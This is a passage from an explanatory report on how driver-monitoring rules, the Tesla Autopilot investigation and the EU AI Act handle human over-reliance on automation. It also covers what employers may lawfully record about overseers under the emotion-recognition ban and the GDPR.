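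UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval rules for these systems in the EU and elsewhere, warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better. It also acknowledges that monitors cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", such as when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

A torque sensor detects small turning forces on the steering wheel, which suggest that someone is holding it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, relied on this sensor alone. The drivers usually stopped a reminder by nudging the wheel with a hand, but they used a knee or another part of the body 126 times. They also turned a small dial on the wheel 554 times, which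 the car accepted as a sign of attention.

The sensor also misses hands that are on the wheel. In 52% of the first reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough to register. A touch-sensitive wheel could detect those hands, but a resting hand is weak evidence of attention. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, then failed to respond to the whole series of warnings.

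Cameras can track the driver's head and eyes. A camera that tracks only the head can miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone in their lap. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe can hide the eyes, and some drivers may cover the camera.

Regulation 171 requires a car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The automation cannot start unless the car can monitor the driver. If eye monitoring fails temporarily, the automation must not take the car out of its lane.

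### From the first reminder to a stop

The regulation sets a time limit for each warning to appear when the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. The table adds up these limits, counting from when the monitor first detects that the driver has looked away or let go of the wheel.

| What the car must do | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
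| Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds, or 20 |
| Tell the driver to take control immediately | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 seconds, or 30 |

At 120 km/h, a car travels 600 metres in 18 seconds. Manufacturers can act sooner, skip stages or give several warnings at once. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop safely. On a motorway, a car that can change lanes by itself must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane when that is safe. Manufacturers must also have a way to lock the driver out of the automation until the next time the car starts, at least when inattention has triggered more than one of these emergency stops.

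Drivers can reset the eye-monitoring sequence by looking back at the road. The regulation requires them to look for at least 0.2 seconds, though a car may require longer. If this were the only rule, a driver could watch a film and glance up every four seconds, so manufacturers must also have a strategy for dealing with repeated short glances away.

The Autopilot version that Mueller and colleagues studied also escalated its warnings in stages. It first showed a grey icon, a message and a flashing blue light, without sound. This stage could last about 15 seconds, whereas Regulation 171 requires a request to hold the wheel to include sound or vibration after 10 seconds at most. The car then showed red icons and played short tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

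Newer rules may let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which would make the camera more important. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed hands-off driving on motorways and overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The Council considers this risky. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) shows that the package would also strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring in an earlier draft but worried that the changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, in which nobody has to watch the road.

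### Distraction warnings and safety ratings

A separate EU rule requires distraction warnings in new vehicles, whether or not they have partial automation. It has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. According to a UK government summary, the system must warn drivers who look at a distracting area for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or more than 6 seconds at lower speeds. The warning must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. In March 2026, UN delegates adopted a similar regulation based on the EU rule (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

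Looking away from the road for even 3.5 seconds can be dangerous. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study in which glances longer than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A two-second limit would catch more of these glances, but it would also interrupt far more drivers who were in no danger.

Euro NCAP, an organisation that rates new cars for safety, encourages manufacturers to go beyond the law. Auto Express reports that the points available for driver monitoring rose from two to 25 in 2026. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) tests for several kinds of inattention:

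- **Long distraction:** one look away from the road lasting three to four seconds.
- **Short distractions:** repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period.
- **Phone use:** repeated glances at a phone, including one held near the line of sight.
- **Sleep:** eyes closed for at least three seconds, with a separate test for "microsleeps" of one to two seconds.
- **Unresponsiveness:** no look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for at least six seconds.

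The protocol separates "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. To earn points, the monitor must work for people of different ages, heights and skin tones, and in daylight and darkness. If dark sunglasses or a hat stop it from working, the car must inform the driver within 10 seconds. Manufacturers provide much of the evidence, and test laboratories check some of the cases.

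Cars can also earn points for responding to inattention without giving another warning. When the driver is distracted, the car must start its collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual. At 120 km/h, a car travels nearly 7 metres in that time.

### The Autopilot investigation

In 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. The agency examined 956 crashes reported between 2018 and August 2023, according to InsideEVs. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

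NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" was inappropriate for such permissive automation. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. These crashes are good evidence that the engagement system let drivers remain dangerously inattentive, but they don't show how often this happened per mile or how many crashes the system's reminders prevented.

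Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 and changed their software remotely. The update was supposed to make warnings more effective, and Teslarati reports that it could suspend repeatedly inattentive drivers from using the steering function. Tesla had updated almost 99% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

That figure only counts the cars that received the update. In April 2024, NHTSA began a second investigation to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little without a comparison, but NHTSA's own tests gave more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began before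 and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

The regulator is also investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still requires the driver to watch the road. In March 2026, it moved one investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). That investigation began after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. A driver monitor alone would not solve this problem, because an attentive driver may not realise that poor visibility has impaired the car's cameras.

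Some crashes that seem to result from over-reliance have another cause. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

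### Learning to satisfy the monitor

The month-long study by Mueller and colleagues shows how people adapt to attention reminders. The study, a project of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent first stage.

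| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Around the first-stage reminders, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in week 4 than in week 1, and looked away from the road and the car's display for 9 points more. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They had learned how to stop the warnings and how long they could do something else before the next one. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings and lockouts would conclude instead that the drivers had become more attentive.

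In the first week, drivers may have learned to nudge the wheel when reminded instead of keeping hold of it. Most of the early reminders came when a driver was already touching the wheel, so holding it was not enough to prevent them, and a quick nudge made them stop.

It is unclear whether this made driving more dangerous. Short lapses are probably safer than long ones, and the escalating warnings did make people respond sooner. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the reminders, so they could not tell whether drivers were less attentive over whole trips. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general.

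In a similar study, 29 people drove a car with Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation than without it. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which drove after an update to the attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers could not tell what effect the update had, because this group had also been chosen for driving a lot on highways.

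### Nuisance warnings and switching off

A reminder to hold the wheel is a false detection if the driver is already holding it and watching the road. The 52% figure suggests that false reminders were common with the torque sensor, though some of the drivers had a hand on the wheel but were looking away from the road.

Reminders can distract drivers. Just before a first-stage reminder, drivers in Mueller's study spent 77% of the time looking towards the road. This fell to 56% during the reminder, because they looked at the central screen where the message appeared. Most looked back soon after the reminder, which had drawn their eyes away from the traffic for about three seconds.

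Little is known about how many drivers switch off distraction warnings or stop using partial automation because of them. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which many regular users found the reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. In their own study, three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip. Some may not have understood the lockout message.

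Euro NCAP's protocol is meant to discourage drivers from switching monitoring off, without constantly bothering them. The monitor must turn on at the start of every journey, and turning it off must take more than a single quick press of a button. However, if the car also responds to distraction by braking earlier, the driver can acknowledge the first distraction warning and silence later ones for the rest of the journey. Cars can also suppress lane warnings when the driver is attentive. Both measures should reduce annoyance, but a driver who silences the distraction warnings without changing their behaviour loses some protection.

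### What could control rooms and clinics copy?

Control room operators have a job much like a driver's, because the automation acts and they have to notice when it goes wrong. A camera could detect that nobody has looked at an important display for ten minutes, and the system could then turn on a light, then play a sound, then call a supervisor. The system should also report when the camera can't see the operator, as Euro NCAP requires in cars. But a control room may have dozens of displays and no single place an operator should be watching. Shutting down a power station or an air traffic control system may also create new dangers, whereas a car can usually pull over or stop.

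A button that operators press to confirm they are paying attention would probably fail in the same way as the steering-wheel nudge and the written logs that Bainbridge criticised. A better check would require operators to report something they could know only from the display, such as which pump is running hottest.

Gaze monitoring is less useful in a clinic, because a radiologist can look at an AI's mark without judging the recommendation. Checking whether they judged it would require a different test, such as planting an error to see if they catch it.

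## What does the law require, and what may an employer record?

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies that sell high-risk AI to help the people overseeing it stay aware of this bias. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's ban on most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily signals already applies. An employer trying to detect over-reliance therefore has to be careful about what it records and infers.

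### Who has to do what?

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For mammogram software, the provider is the company that makes it, the deployer is the hospital, and the person overseeing it is the radiologist.

Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education and border control. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that people may rely on the output automatically or too heavily.

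The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer such as a hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The article does not mention automation bias.

Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. For other systems, the Act requires awareness of the risk of over-reliance but doesn't prescribe a particular check.

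### Awareness and resistance

A warning on the login screen could make radiologists aware of automation bias without changing any of their decisions. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid was fallible but still followed most of its wrong directives.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat notifying overseers as enough to meet the duty. They argue that it is not enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a provider has to check that its measures work. No court has tested this reading, since the article does not apply yet.

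To show that overseers resist the bias, a provider would need evidence about their decisions, such as the share of planted errors they catch with and without the warning. Article 14 does not require such a test or set a maximum rate of over-reliance.

### When do the duties begin?

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

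| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed purposes, such as hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment moved machinery to separate rules, but medical devices remain covered, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

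Systems already on the market when the duties begin, including new copies of the same model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy scan-reading software in 2030 that was not designed to meet Article 14, as long as the first copy went on sale before August 2028 and the design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

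The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### Is awareness too weak a duty?

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the law for placing the duty on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital, as deployer, controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect automation bias. They argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers have to address the causes they control.

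Over-reliance is also hard to prove in court. A legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, which is rarely enough to establish a bias. Repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. These witnesses might look at what overseers knew about the bias and how quickly they decided, though timing alone would be weak evidence.

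An AI system's provider, the employer using it and a court may not agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider considers its results fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. The employer may still decide that the process was fair, because picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage, so a court could disagree with both.

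Article 14 does not apply to some systems. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and is not meant to influence that assessment without proper human review. Automation bias may cause the system to influence the person even if the provider did not intend it to.

There is a reasonable case for the rule as written. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and which remedies work, so a detailed legal requirement could force every provider to adopt a measure that helps in one job and harms in another. Cognitive forcing, for example, reduced over-reliance in one experiment but did not help physicians in another. A provider that had to minimise over-reliance might make its system express needless doubt, which would lead people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn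 that this could happen even under the present wording, because the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. They suggest that the new technical standards refer to current research on all the relevant biases, which would let the requirements change with the evidence.

The US road safety regulator judged Tesla Autopilot's checks on drivers too weak for foreseeable misuse, without having to prove that any particular driver had automation bias. The recall that followed was a stronger response than requiring awareness of that bias, but it came after people had died. The same approach would be harder to apply to hiring software, because its mistakes are less visible than crashes.

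### The data protection supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper does not interpret the law, but it describes what organisations can do to make human oversight work:

- Give operators enough time, and make sure they can override the system without fear of punishment.
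- Train them on examples of the system's failures.
- Consider asking for their own decision first, when the task is not urgent.
- Have outside auditors examine how much they depend on the system.
- Use planted cases to keep them alert, and second reviewers for critical decisions.

The first recommendation addresses workplace pressure not to override a system, which an operator's awareness cannot remove. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override software that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser under such a manager might recognise a wrong classification and still accept it.

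Some of the other recommendations have weaker support. The EDPS cites the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues as evidence that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias. But in that experiment, missed alarms in training did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Training should therefore include wrong recommendations as well as missed alarms.

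Audits also need more than an acceptance rate. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often VioGén was right.

### Does the emotion ban cover fatigue and attention?

The AI Act limits which signals auditors and employers can use to measure dependence. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education from *biometric data*, which here means data about the body or behaviour, including faces, voices, typing rhythm, eye movements and brain activity. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

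The main official interpretation of the ban is in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final word. About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

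The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. An employer can therefore use AI to detect fatigue in pilots or drivers and prevent accidents.

Attention is harder to classify because the guidelines say a university may track where students look during an online exam, but may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. The ban on emotion recognition also covers workplaces, so a similar distinction probably applies there. Recording that a control room operator has not looked at a display for ten minutes is legally safer than inferring that the operator is bored.

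The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception requires a certified medical device, and the safety exception does not cover an employer's general stress monitoring. Neither exception covers detecting burnout or depression at work, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). A hospital could argue that spotting anxious radiologists prevents misdiagnosis, but it would be unwise to rely on the safety exception.

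The guidelines are less strict about training, and allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results never reach human resources and cannot affect their job. A hospital might be able to use a training simulator under the same conditions.

### Click logs, gaze tracking and EEG

The legal position depends more on what the employer infers than on which device it uses. The table shows how the guidelines apply to three kinds of record.

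| Record | Probably outside the ban | Probably banned |
|---|---|---|
| Click log | Which images the radiologist opened, and when | Inferring frustration from typing rhythm |
| Gaze tracking | Which part of the scan the radiologist looked at | Inferring anxiety from eye movements |
| EEG | Detecting fatigue to prevent accidents | Inferring anger or anxiety from brain activity |

The ban would apply to software that inferred a doctor's annoyance from typing rhythm, but not to software that inferred it from the doctor's written reasons for overriding an alert, because the meaning of typed text is not biometric data. Software that analyzed the written reasons could still be intrusive.

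Trust is the most difficult case. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and surprise, but not trust. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, though, and warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so the ban may or may not cover an EEG sensor that infers it. Such sensors often respond to mental effort or arousal instead of trust, so an employer who used one would be taking a serious legal risk for a poor measurement.

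### Data protection and workers' objections

A record that the emotion ban doesn't cover can still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A log that links decisions to a particular radiologist is personal data. The hospital needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose for collecting it, must collect no more than it needs, and can't keep it indefinitely. Employees' consent is rarely a sound basis, because they may not feel free to refuse. EEG recordings may also reveal a medical condition, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

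When the AI Act's high-risk rules begin, employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They will have to keep the logs the system generates for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. This duty covers the system's own logs and does not permit an employer to add an eye tracker. AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour is also high-risk, so an AI-based reliance detector may need its own human overseer.

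Heavy reliance can also affect the rights of the people being judged. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A log showing that staff almost never depart from the score could help a rejected applicant argue that the decision was automated.

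Workers may reasonably object even to lawful monitoring. An employer could collect a log for patient safety and later use it to compare how fast people work or to choose whom to dismiss. The US privacy group EPIC has called for bans on emotion recognition, as it notes in its *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024). The Commission's guidelines justify the EU ban partly by the unequal power of employers and workers. The EDPS recommends giving workers' representatives a say in how organisations design and use these systems. Countries can also adopt laws or allow collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does, under a provision included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

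### Who gets the blame?

Reliance records can make a fault in the system look like an operator's carelessness. The EDPS uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for this problem. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the person nearest the system takes the blame, which protects the technology.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. US investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from reacting in time and that Uber had done too little to ensure that the driver was watching the road. A log of the driver's gaze would have recorded the distraction but not Uber's inadequate oversight.

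A log should record the operator's workload, the evidence on the screen and the version of the AI, as well as what the operator did. Without the workload, a benefits officer who approved a wrong recommendation after 12 seconds could look careless, even if a quota of 300 cases an hour left only 12 seconds for each.

Employers should be especially cautious about disciplining someone over a reliance score. Even airport screeners' scores, which come from hundreds of planted images, are often too imprecise for decisions about individuals. Results pooled across operators are safer and can still show whether a display or quota needs to change.

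But an employer may prefer not to collect even pooled results. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, if shown, could count as evidence that a provider or deployer had failed in its duties. A hospital that measured over-reliance could then face more legal risk than one that never looked for it. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating the failure to measure over-reliance as a fault too.
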